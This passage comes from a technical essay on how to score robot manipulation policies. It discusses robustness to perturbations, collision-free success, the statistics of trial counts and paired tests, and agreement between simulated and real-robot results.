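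The area also depends on how the tester spaces the levels. The blur spreads each point over 5, 9 or 15 pixels. If the horizontal axis shows this width, with an unblurred image counted as one pixel, the area for π0.5 falls to about 46%, because the last interval, where success is lowest, is wider than the others. The definition of the score must therefore specify the horizontal axis.

The curves in *LIBERO-MOR* show a large, unexplained loss of success at even the mildest perturbation levels, which affects every drop and ratio calculated from them. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of clean rollouts but in no more than 76% at the mildest level of any perturbation. Even light image compression, at a JPEG quality of 90 out of 100, lowers its success rate to 74.5%. OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and GR00T N1.7 lose at least 22 points at the mildest level of every perturbation, and TBD-VLA loses at least 17. Oddly, π0.5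 succeeds more often with five extra objects on the table (93.0%) than with one (75.5%).

Chen and colleagues distinguish the initial loss from the response to stronger blur, and attribute small reversals to chance or to effects along the robot's path. A rise of 17.5 points is not small, however, and such different perturbations are unlikely to all lower success by about the same amount at their mildest. Something else may differ between the clean and perturbed rollouts. If so, TBD-VLA's flat curve means that blur hardly affects it, and a fairer baseline for π0.5 might be about 74%, which would raise π0.5's overall relative robustness from 65% to roughly 85%.

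A standard should require running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero and checking that success matches the nominal rate, since an error in the baseline changes every drop and ratio computed from it. Such an error has less effect on comparisons of perturbed success between policies, provided that the unexplained loss is similar for all of them.

How policies rank can also depend on how strong a change the tester picks. In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on LIBERO's Spatial suite at five levels of visual change, with 600 rollouts per policy at each level. The higher levels combine brightness changes, noise, image shifts and masked patches.

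| Policy | Unchanged | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 56.7% | 0.7% |
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 1.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT ranks last through level 2 and second at level 3. A test at level 1 would show little difference between clean and perturbed performance, and a test at level 4 would show every policy to be almost useless. The measures also rank the policies differently at level 3. OpenVLA-OFT has the smallest drop, 35.3 points, but π0.5 has the highest success rate and keeps the largest share of its original success rate.

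The test set-up may explain part of the reversal. The masks are the same size in pixels for every policy, but OpenVLA and UniVLA receive smaller images. Two masks of 60 by 60 pixels cover up to 14% of the image for these policies, compared with up to 11% for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the two policies that lead at level 3. Those two also have a second camera on the wrist. Lin and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the complete systems they tested and do not credit any particular design.

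### The case for one headline score

A profile over every property and strength is the best tool for an engineer, but it does not determine which policy to use. It also leaves room for selective reporting, because with 66 perturbed results per policy, almost any research team could find a few on which its own system wins. A headline score fixed in advance removes that choice and gives developers a common target.

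The best headline score seems to be success under perturbation, averaged over the published random sample and calculated separately for each task family. It is easy to interpret, is defined for every policy, and can't be raised by making nominal performance worse. The nominal rate should be reported beside it. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar order, with clean and perturbed success first, then relative robustness with its denominator, then the profiles and severity curves. They do not propose a single headline number for object changes, so the choice of one here is an inference.

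### Success without harmful contact

All these measures start from a judgement of success or failure, and a robot can succeed while doing damage. A policy that puts a mug on the shelf and knocks over a vase has completed its task. Li and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure to RoboPRO, their benchmark of household tasks. Let $G_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ succeeds and $C_i$ be 1 if it includes harmful contact. Over $N$ rollouts, the collision-free success rate is

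$$\mathrm{HSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i(1-C_i).$$

The abbreviation stands for "hard success rate". Contact counts as harmful if a non-target object moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 N. Li and colleagues introduced these limits because counting every touch as harmful would treat a 2 mm nudge the same as a sweep that knocks a cup off the table.

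They tested three policies in tidy scenes and in scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles, 20 rollouts per task in each condition.

| Policy | Tidy: success | Tidy: collision-free | Cluttered: success | Cluttered: collision-free | Cluttered successes with harmful contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 66% | 61% | 48% | about 21% |
| π0 | 60% | 56% | 47% | 33% | about 30% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 47% | 40% | 28% | about 30% |

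Accounting for collisions does not change the ranking of the three policies here, but it does change how acceptable their results are. In the larger kitchen with clutter, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in 65% of rollouts, but only 33% and 39% of their rollouts, respectively, succeeded without harmful contact. About half of X-VLA's successes there involved contact that would be unwelcome in a real kitchen.

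Collision-free success omits damage done during failures, since a failed rollout scores zero whether or not it had a collision. When Li and colleagues changed the appearance of objects or introduced unfamiliar ones, π0's success rate went from 50% to 49% and its collision-free success stayed at 43%, but the share of rollouts with harmful contact rose from 27% to 32%. The extra collisions must have been in failed rollouts. The pattern was the same for π0.5 on longer tasks. Harmful contact occurred in 19% of rollouts on single-skill tasks and 32% on tasks with several steps, while successful rollouts with harmful contact stayed at 9% of all rollouts. A protocol should therefore also report the collision rate across all rollouts.

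The limits need adapting for object-centric tests. A cup that moves 1.1 cm counts the same as one that falls on the floor, so the recorded distances and forces would be worth publishing alongside the yes-or-no result. If a tester makes a drawer stiffer, opening it may legitimately take more than 10 N, and the handle would need its own limit. The rules also cover only non-target objects and furniture, so a robot that squeezes its target bottle until it cracks would pass if nothing else were on the table.

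### Stage by stage

For the target object itself, a more useful measure is the number of slips, meaning the times a held object unintentionally loses contact with the gripper. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) records slips in eight simulated two-arm tasks, along with the length and jerkiness of the movement, collisions, coordination between the arms, and whether the robot completed each stage of the task.

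Policies with similar success rates can differ in how smoothly they move and how often they let an object slip. In a test where the robot had to lift a tray that started at varying angles, four policies succeeded in 63% to 76% of attempts, and the differences were not statistically significant. One of them, ACT, moved more smoothly than two of the others and let the tray slip less often than all three. With a deformed object, more frequent slips could indicate a weak grip before the success rate falls.

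Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation with success in 59.4% of the pairs of task and behaviour measure, far more than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The measures are still not good substitutes for success, because the direction of the correlation varied between tasks. Some of the correlation may also reflect how long attempts last, since a failed robot often keeps moving until the time limit. In Lin and colleagues' rollouts, for example, successful clean attempts took a median of 102 actions and every failure took 240.

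Stage results are easier to interpret. If a task has stages 1 to $n$, each of which requires the one before it,

$$P(\text{success})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(\text{stage }k\mid\text{stages }1,\ldots,k-1).$$

Suppose a robot grasps a plug in 95% of attempts, aligns it in 90% of those, and inserts it in 90% of the aligned cases, for an overall success rate of 77%. A thicker grip that cuts grasping to 60% and a wider connector that cuts insertion to 57% would each reduce the overall rate to about 49%, but they would need different repairs.

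*RoboEval* contains similar cases. When picking a book up from a table, most policies failed to push it into position, while ACT usually managed the push but then failed to lift the book. When closing a box, two policies never properly reached the lid, and the other two reached it but could not close it. Stage results are also useful when every policy scores near zero. No policy exceeded 4% on the hardest version of a book-shelving task, but pushing and lifting were still identifiable from the logs as the main obstacles.

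A protocol has to define stages by what happens to the object, such as "the book is off the table", so that a policy is not marked as failing a stage that its way of lifting the book doesn't require. It should also require reporting how many rollouts reached each stage. If only five of 100 rollouts reach insertion, an insertion rate of 80% is based on only four successes.

Behaviour measures are harder to turn into a ranking, because smoothness, slips and path length have no common unit. On an easy valve-turning task where three policies were almost perfect, *RoboEval* describes ACT's movement as better in the text but Diffusion Policy's as better in a figure caption. A standard could report these measures for diagnosis and leave them out of the headline score.

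## How many trials a comparison needs

Every robustness score depends on success rates, which testers estimate from a limited number of rollouts. Suppose one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts and another in 16, a gap of ten percentage points. Two policies that both had a true success rate of 85% would show a gap at least that large in about half of such tests, so the result is very weak evidence that the first policy is better.

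### The uncertainty in a success rate

If a policy has a true success rate $p$ and its $n$ rollouts are independent, the number of successes $k$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval excludes a true success rate $p$ if, at that rate, the chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit solves $p^{20}=0.025$, which gives 83.2%, so the interval still includes a policy that fails one time in six.

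The Wilson interval is a quicker approximation. With $\hat p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit is 83.9%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an interval of zero width in this case, so a protocol should not allow it for rates near 0% or 100%.

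To compare two policies, testers have to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good policies. A power of 80% means that they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

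independent trials. Telling 60% from 80% takes 82 trials per policy, telling 60% from 70% takes 356, and telling 60% from 65% takes 1,471.

Showing that one policy's success rate drops more than another's when the object changes requires comparing four success rates instead of two. Detecting a difference of the same size therefore takes roughly twice as many trials per condition and four times as many rollouts in total.

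### The counts that benchmarks use

*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on physical robots, reports that studies in the field usually run 10 to 20 trials and calculates that an interval of ±5 percentage points requires about 380. Evaluations on simulated benchmarks use more rollouts in total but often few per task. *Harness VLA* (2026), for example, uses ten per task on LIBERO and five on RoboCasa365. The last column of the table gives the Wilson margin for an observed success rate of 50%.

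| Test | Rollouts | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Harness VLA*, one RoboCasa365 task | 5 | ±33 |
| Yang and colleagues, one *RoboLab* task | 10 | ±26 |
| Goel and colleagues, one printed object | 20 | ±20 |
| Wang and colleagues, one LIBERO task, one run | 50 | ±13 |
| Goel and colleagues, one simulated shape for grasping | 64 | ±12 |
| Chen and colleagues, one perturbation at one strength, all tasks | 200 | ±7 |

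Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ten rollouts give only a coarse result for a single task. They recommend at least 100 rollouts per task to draw conclusions about single tasks or about differences of less than ten points.

Repeating a test from the same start states measures the policy's own randomness but does not cover more cases. Wang and colleagues ran LIBERO three times, for a total of 6,000 rollouts per policy, but all three runs used the same official start states. The policy's randomness can be large. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fixed every random setting in the simulator and still found that average success differed by 8 to 10 percentage points between identical experiments. The remaining variation came from the random noise that the policy uses to generate its actions.

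When a claim is about a method rather than one trained network, variation between training runs also matters. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two designs five times each and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. The designs averaged 79.0% and 77.9%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points between training runs. Comparing a single run of each could easily have reversed a one-point lead, although the first design was ahead for all five seeds.

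### Testing both policies on the same cases

Some deformed bottles are hard for every policy. If two policies attempt different bottles, one may get an easier set by luck. A paired design prevents this by giving both policies the same task, object, perturbation and start state. The comparison then depends on the cases where one policy succeeds and the other fails. Suppose two policies attempt the same 100 cases:

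| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 55 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 25 |

A succeeds in 70% of cases and B in 60%. The 80 cases with equal outcomes don't affect the difference. If the policies were equally good, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to favour A or B. McNemar's test calculates how surprising a split of 15 to 5 would be. With $b$ cases for A and $c$ for B, the exact two-sided p-value is

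$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c},$$

with a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.041. The same success rates from two separate sets of 100 cases would give about 0.14, which is not significant at the 5% level. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses this formula for fewer than 25 disagreements and a chi-squared approximation for more. Its physical trials match the start conditions and also the random noise that the policies use.

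The required number of pairs depends on how often the policies disagree, meaning that one succeeds and the other fails. By a standard formula, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 155 pairs if the policies disagree on 20% of cases and 234 if they disagree on 30%. If their outcomes are unrelated, they disagree on 46% of cases and the comparison takes 359 pairs, so pairing does not reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, gives 57 pairs for a 20-point difference, which matches the formula at 30% disagreement. For a five-point difference, *PhAIL* estimates 600 to 1,500 pairs.

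These gains require cases that match. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that the tenth rollout of one policy may not start from the same state as the tenth rollout of another. In its invented example, matching by rollout number instead of start state changes the p-value from 0.109 to 0.00003. The example overstates the danger because it also raises the difference in success from 15 to 40 points, and matching the same results differently cannot change either policy's total. But the recommended remedy of recording an identifier for every start state and checking that the identifiers agree before running the statistical test is sensible and takes little effort.

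Trials on physical robots are hard to match exactly, especially across laboratories. *RoboArena* (2025) therefore lets the scenes and tasks vary, compares policies two at a time without telling the evaluator which is which, and combines many comparisons into a ranking. Deformed objects would suit this design, since a laboratory could test both policies on the same printed bottle.

### Why the number of objects matters

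A thousand grasps of ten bottles provide much less information about bottles in general than a thousand grasps of a thousand bottles. If one bottle has an awkward neck, most of the hundred grasps on it may fail for the same reason. Let the true success rate vary between objects with standard deviation $\sigma$, around an average of $p$. With $J$ objects and $m$ rollouts on each, the standard error of the average is

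$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{J}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{Jm}}.$$

More rollouts per object reduce only the second term. The table assumes an average success rate of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between objects.

| Objects | Rollouts per object | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
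| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

With ten objects, running ten times as many rollouts barely improves the estimate. Wrongly treating the first row's 1,000 rollouts as independent would give an error of 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the true error.

To compare two policies, testers can likewise calculate the difference in success rate for each object and base the interval on the spread of those differences. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across objects. With 22 objects, the number Goel and colleagues used in their grasping experiments, the 95% interval cannot be narrower than about ±6.7 points, however many times the robot grasps each object.

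Deformed versions of one mesh also belong in one group. Fifty variants of each of two bottles give 100 shapes but represent only two original bottles. The right unit depends on the claim. A claim about bottles in general has to allow for other objects, but a score that covers only the published shapes does not. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes the more general kind of claim, because it defines average performance over a distribution of environments, including their objects, and draws each test environment independently from that distribution.

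*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, has the same problem when jobs follow one another without a reset, because a misplaced part can affect later jobs. The analysis should therefore treat the whole run as the statistical unit or model the dependence between jobs. The paper also cautions that the usual corrections for grouped data can be unreliable with few groups, as would be the case in an object-centric test with five objects.

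### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed number of trials is wasteful if one policy is clearly better. But testers who check the result after every batch, and continue until it is significant, give chance many opportunities to produce a false positive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, showed in simulation that a conventional test exceeds its error limit when used this way. Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, which allows a check after every pair of trials:

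1. The tester chooses an error limit $\alpha$, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, $N_{\max}$.
2. For every number of trials $n$ up to that maximum, the program lists all possible pairs of success counts.
3. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the two policies had the same success rate, for a range of such rates.
4. It marks as many pairs as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total risk of a false positive by trial $n$ at or below $n\alpha/N_{\max}$.
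5. The tester runs the policies and stops when the counts reach a marked pair. If they never do, the test ends without a decision.

The program completes steps 2 to 4 before the first rollout. Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to results from physical robots (the first four rows) and from simulation. The spill row compares one policy's results with a familiar towel and mug to its results with a chequered towel and a taller mug. The first carrot row also compares one policy under two conditions, which differ in how often distracting objects are present. The second carrot row compares two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA.

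| Task | Success rates | Trials available per policy | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, more or fewer distractors | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
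| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

On the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for running every trial. It saves little or nothing when the policies perform similarly. Snyder and colleagues estimate that deciding either carrot comparison would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy, if the observed success rates are the true ones.

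STEP assumes independent trials from the same distribution. The towel experiment repeated five start conditions ten times each, so its result is stronger evidence about those five conditions than about towels in general. An object-centric test should draw a new object for each trial, in random order, because otherwise the test might stop before reaching the hard objects. STEP also uses only the two success totals, so it loses the advantage of pairing.

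Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. It starts with a capital of $X_0=1$. If the new and old policies score $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ between 0 and 1 in round $n$, the capital becomes

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\left[1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right],\qquad 0\le\xi_n\le1.$$

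The program sets the stake $\xi_n$ from earlier rounds only. If the new policy is no better, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ set to 5%, the test therefore stops when the capital reaches 20. If the stake stayed at 0.5 and the new policy led by half a point in every round, this would take 14 rounds. A round with equal scores leaves the capital unchanged, so N-SCORE can benefit from paired cases.

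Snyder and colleagues reanalysed an existing study of five simulated and five physical tasks. The table gives the total rollouts for both policies.

| Method | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older betting method, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

Most of the saving comes from the richer scores, since WSR saves about as much as N-SCORE when it uses them. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage with continuous scores from *RoboArena*, where it separated four policies in 1,419 rollouts, while WSR used 1,881 and could not separate two of them.

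A policy that always grasps the plug but never inserts it can have a higher average partial-credit score than one that sometimes completes the task. So if the headline score is the success rate, a lead in partial credit cannot replace a test of success. Stopping a sequential test early also tends to exaggerate the gap between policies, because the test stops when the gap looks large. Sequential tests are therefore suitable for choosing between two policies, but a published score should come from the full list of cases.

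### Many policies and many perturbations

Comparing two policies on eight object properties at three strengths takes 24 tests. If the policies perform equally well in every condition and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a difference would count as significant only if its p-value were below about 0.2%. This keeps the chance of any false positive across the 24 tests to at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

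Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes 356 trials per policy for a single comparison. Seventeen policies form 136 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the requirement to about 880. A protocol can limit this increase by making the headline score its main comparison and treating the rest as exploratory. *When One Step Is Enough* does something similar, adjusting its results for single tasks but not its overall result. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark from outside robotics, leaves its p-values unadjusted but treats only those below 0.001 as confirmed. It also publishes the number of disagreements behind each paired test, so readers can see how few cases may support a result.

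A claim that one policy is better on every task needs no correction for multiple tests, because every test has to succeed. In the STEP experiments, Snyder and colleagues tested whether one policy was better on all three simulated tasks. They limited the false positive rate to 1% for each task and reported a combined limit of 3%. But if the policy is not better on one of the tasks, the claim is wrongly accepted only when that task's test gives a false positive, so the combined risk is also at most 1%. A correction is needed for the claim that a policy is better on at least one task.

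### The worst of many shapes

The lowest of many measured success rates tends to fall below the true rate, even if every measurement is sound. Suppose 200 deformed bottles all have a true success rate of 80%, and the policy attempts each one 64 times. The lowest observed result will typically be 42 successes, or about 66%, so a reported 14-point drop on the "worst" bottle would be due entirely to chance.

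The tester can remove this bias by choosing the shape first and then measuring it again with new start states and new policy noise. In this example, the second result would be close to 80%. If the tester reruns ten shapes and again reports the lowest rate, some bias returns. With 400 new trials on each of ten such bottles, the lowest rate would average about 77%.

Goel and colleagues do not describe rerunning the worst shape in simulation with new trials, so its score comes from the same trials that identified it. They did run new trials with four printed shapes on physical robots, where success fell by 35 to 67.5 points, so selection does not explain those failures.

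The bias is also too small to explain most of the drop that Goel and colleagues report for simulated grasping. If 100 shapes all kept a true success rate of 80%, the worst would typically score 43 out of 64, a relative drop of 16%. The reported average drop is 76.3%. But the bias is much larger for objects that the policy can barely grasp. If the true rate were 25%, the lowest they accepted for an unchanged object, the worst of 100 shapes that all kept that rate would typically score 8 out of 64. That relative drop of 50% meets their definition of a catastrophic failure, and chance alone would produce one in about two-thirds of searches. The bias is negligible in the drawer experiments, which used 4,096 trials per shape.

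Retesting the selected shape with 400 new attempts would narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points and add only 6% to the 6,400 attempts in one grasping search.

### A rule for reporting scores

The following rule is an inference from these calculations.

- For a sampled score, publish with each success rate the numbers of original objects, shapes and rollouts, and a 95% interval based on the variation between objects. For each comparison, add the number of cases that only one of the two policies solved, the number of other comparisons made, and any rule for stopping early.
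- For a worst-case score, publish the size of the search and the success rate from fresh trials on the one shape selected beforehand. Add an upper 95% limit for that rate. If the policy fails all 64 fresh trials, for example, its true success rate on that shape is at most 4.6% with 95% confidence. The rate from the search itself should appear only as the reason for choosing the shape.

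## From simulated objects to real ones

Running more trials in a simulator makes a success rate more precise, but it can't show that a real plug would jam where the simulated one does. A simulator calculates contact at intervals. Goel and colleagues ran theirs at 60 steps per second, with two substeps each, so a plug moving at 10 cm per second travels about 0.8 mm between calculations. Simulators also usually reduce friction to one or two numbers per pair of surfaces and treat fingertips as rigid, although many real ones have soft pads. Approximating an object's shape with simplified convex pieces adds more error to the contact calculation.

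These errors can make a deformed object look either harder or easier to manipulate than it is. A search for failures makes false alarms more likely because it keeps whichever shape gives the lowest success rate. If two convex pieces meet in a small ridge that catches on the simulated socket, the search will favour that shape even though the policy didn't cause the failure. Ruling this out requires testing the policy on a physical copy of the object.

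### The printed plugs, bottle and screwdriver

Goel and colleagues printed two deformed USB plugs in PLA, a common printing plastic, and tested each 40 times on an xArm 6 robot arm. They spread the plug's starting positions relative to the socket evenly over the range used in training. For grasping, they printed a deformed mustard bottle and a deformed screwdriver, and a Franka arm attempted each object 20 times from random positions on a table. The intervals below use the Wilson formula given earlier.

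| Object | Real success | 95% interval | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, nominal | 90% | 77–96% | 96% |
| USB plug, first deformed shape | 22.5% | 12–38% | 25% |
| USB plug, second deformed shape | 55% | 40–69% | 45% |
| Mustard bottle, nominal | 80% | 58–92% | not listed |
| Mustard bottle, deformed | 30% | 15–52% | not listed |
| Screwdriver, nominal | 90% | 70–97% | not listed |
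| Screwdriver, deformed | 35% | 18–57% | not listed |

No deformed object's interval overlaps with that of its nominal version, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the four drops. The prints were also physically usable, since policies trained further on the deformed plugs inserted them in more than 80% of attempts.

The simulated and real success rates for the plugs differ by 2.5 to 10 percentage points, which is close given that the simulated arm was a Franka and the real one an xArm 6 with a different controller. The team also multiplied all of the policy's actions by a fixed factor to suit the real arm. If they chose that factor so that the nominal plug went in, the match on the nominal plug is weaker evidence than the match on the deformed ones. Even a small discrepancy can change a plug's label. The second deformed plug reduced the policy's success by 53% relative to the nominal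 plug in simulation but by 39% on the robot, so by the measured rates it is a CrashShape only in simulation.

The nominal object has to be made of the same material as the deformed one, because a manufactured plug and a PLA print differ in friction and stiffness as well as shape. Goel and colleagues state that they also printed the nominal bottle and screwdriver in PLA. For the nominal plug, the evidence is a photograph caption that refers to the plug and its two deformed variants together, then mentions "3D-printed variants". This suggests that the nominal plug was printed too, but the wording is not conclusive.

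The number of trials with the nominal plug is also uncertain, because the paper specifies 40 trials only for each deformed shape. The table's interval for the nominal plug assumes 40 trials. With 20, it would be 70% to 97%, still just above the interval for the second deformed plug.

The experiment covers four deformed shapes in one laboratory. It includes no drawers, although the largest simulated drop was on a drawer task, and it omits the insertion policy that uses a 3D scan. The team simplified the plug meshes into convex pieces before printing, as they had for the simulator. Both tests therefore used nearly the same geometry, which makes the comparison of contact physics fairer but means the prints could not reveal an error caused by the simplification.

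The policy had failed in simulation on all four shapes. Printing only such shapes can expose false alarms but not missed failures, where the policy succeeds in simulation but fails on the real robot. A protocol should therefore also print deformed shapes on which the policy succeeds in simulation. Goel and colleagues caution that the transfer they observed "cannot be assumed universally across all tasks and object types".

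### What counts as agreement

A protocol could require a simulator to reproduce real-world success rates, the real-world ranking of the policies, or the real-world ranking of the perturbations from mildest to most damaging. A simulator can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so each needs its own measure.

Let $x_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy $i$ and $y_i$ its real one, for $N$ policies. The mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses to check a learned simulator for surgical robots, measures whether the simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic:

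$$\mathrm{MBE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i).$$

A protocol should report both the bias and the average absolute gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias. For the three plugs, counting shapes instead of policies, the bias is −0.5 points, while the average absolute gap is 6.2 points.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line:

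$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates can be 1 even if every simulated rate is 30 points too low. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it depends only on their order.

Neither correlation directly shows how costly a ranking mistake would be. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does. For each policy, *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, it finds the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side and takes the largest real gap among them. It then averages these gaps:

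$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|y_i-y_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator and the robot rank policies $i$ and $j$ in different orders, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 60% and 20% of real attempts, and in 50%, 55% and 10% of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the best two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, even though someone who relied on the simulator would have chosen the second-best policy.

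A high correlation can also come from including policies that are easy to tell apart. Almost any simulator is enough to distinguish a policy that works from one that never does. *Tacinf* (2026), a system for manipulation with touch sensors, reports a correlation of 0.998 over eight policy variants. Two of the variants never succeeded, and without them the correlation is 0.961, which is still strong.

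Pooling tasks has a similar effect. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs. If one task is much easier than another both in simulation and in reality, that difference alone raises the correlation, even when the simulator ranks the methods badly within each task. *H2RBench* avoids this problem for the MMRV by calculating it within tasks.

A high correlation can also arise by chance when the sample is small. The three plugs give a correlation of 0.97, but three unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a positive correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

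### How well recent simulators agree with robots

Chen and colleagues describe *RoboDojo*'s simulated and physical rankings as only partly aligned. Ten policies appear in both, and their published average success rates give a Spearman correlation of about 0.63. π0.5 ranks first in both, while InternVLA-A1, another VLA, ranks eighth in simulation and second with physical robots. All 13 of InternVLA-A1's successes on the robots came from three of the 18 tasks, so its second place depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

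These results show that a policy's rank on a simulated leaderboard doesn't carry over to a different set of physical tasks. They don't measure the simulator's accuracy, because the simulated and physical tasks are not matched pairs.

Studies with matched tasks find better agreement, although mostly in the order of policies or the overall trend. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt two real tasks in simulation and ran the same trained networks in both. Simulated success equaled real success in one case and was 7 to 14 points lower in the others, and the comparison between policies held. A gap that varies this much could still reverse the order of two policies whose scores are a few points apart. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for soft toys and rope. On one toy-packing task, success peaked after 5,000 training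 steps and had declined sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. Some success rates differed between the two, which the paper attributes to differences in appearance and dynamics and to having only 16 to 27 attempts per network.

Simulated and real tests can agree on task success but not on harmful contact. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four matched settings and found that simulated and real rates correlated at 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for violations of safety rules. Simulation reproduced the kinds of accidents that happened on the robot, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but did not predict how often they happened. A collision-free success rate measured on deformed objects in simulation would therefore need a separate check on a real robot.

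The most relevant study for object changes is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). It tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, on a real robot and in three existing simulated benchmarks: VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM. The tests changed the vision, layout or language, or replaced the manipulated object with an unfamiliar one. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the policies' simulated and real rankings.

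| Benchmark | Vision | Layout | Language | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In VLA-Arena, the simulated ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly under language changes but no better than chance under visual changes. Agreement between simulation and reality on one kind of change is thus poor evidence of agreement on another, so a simulator for object-centric tests has to pass a comparison with real results on changed objects. In REALM, the two policies that did best with unfamiliar objects in simulation were also the best two on the real robot, but the policy that ranked third in simulation came last on the robot.

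The same study ranked the perturbations by how much they hurt performance. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by changes to layout, language and vision. REALM reproduced this ranking. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt it most and unfamiliar objects had a comparatively mild effect, so a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would probably fix the wrong weakness first.

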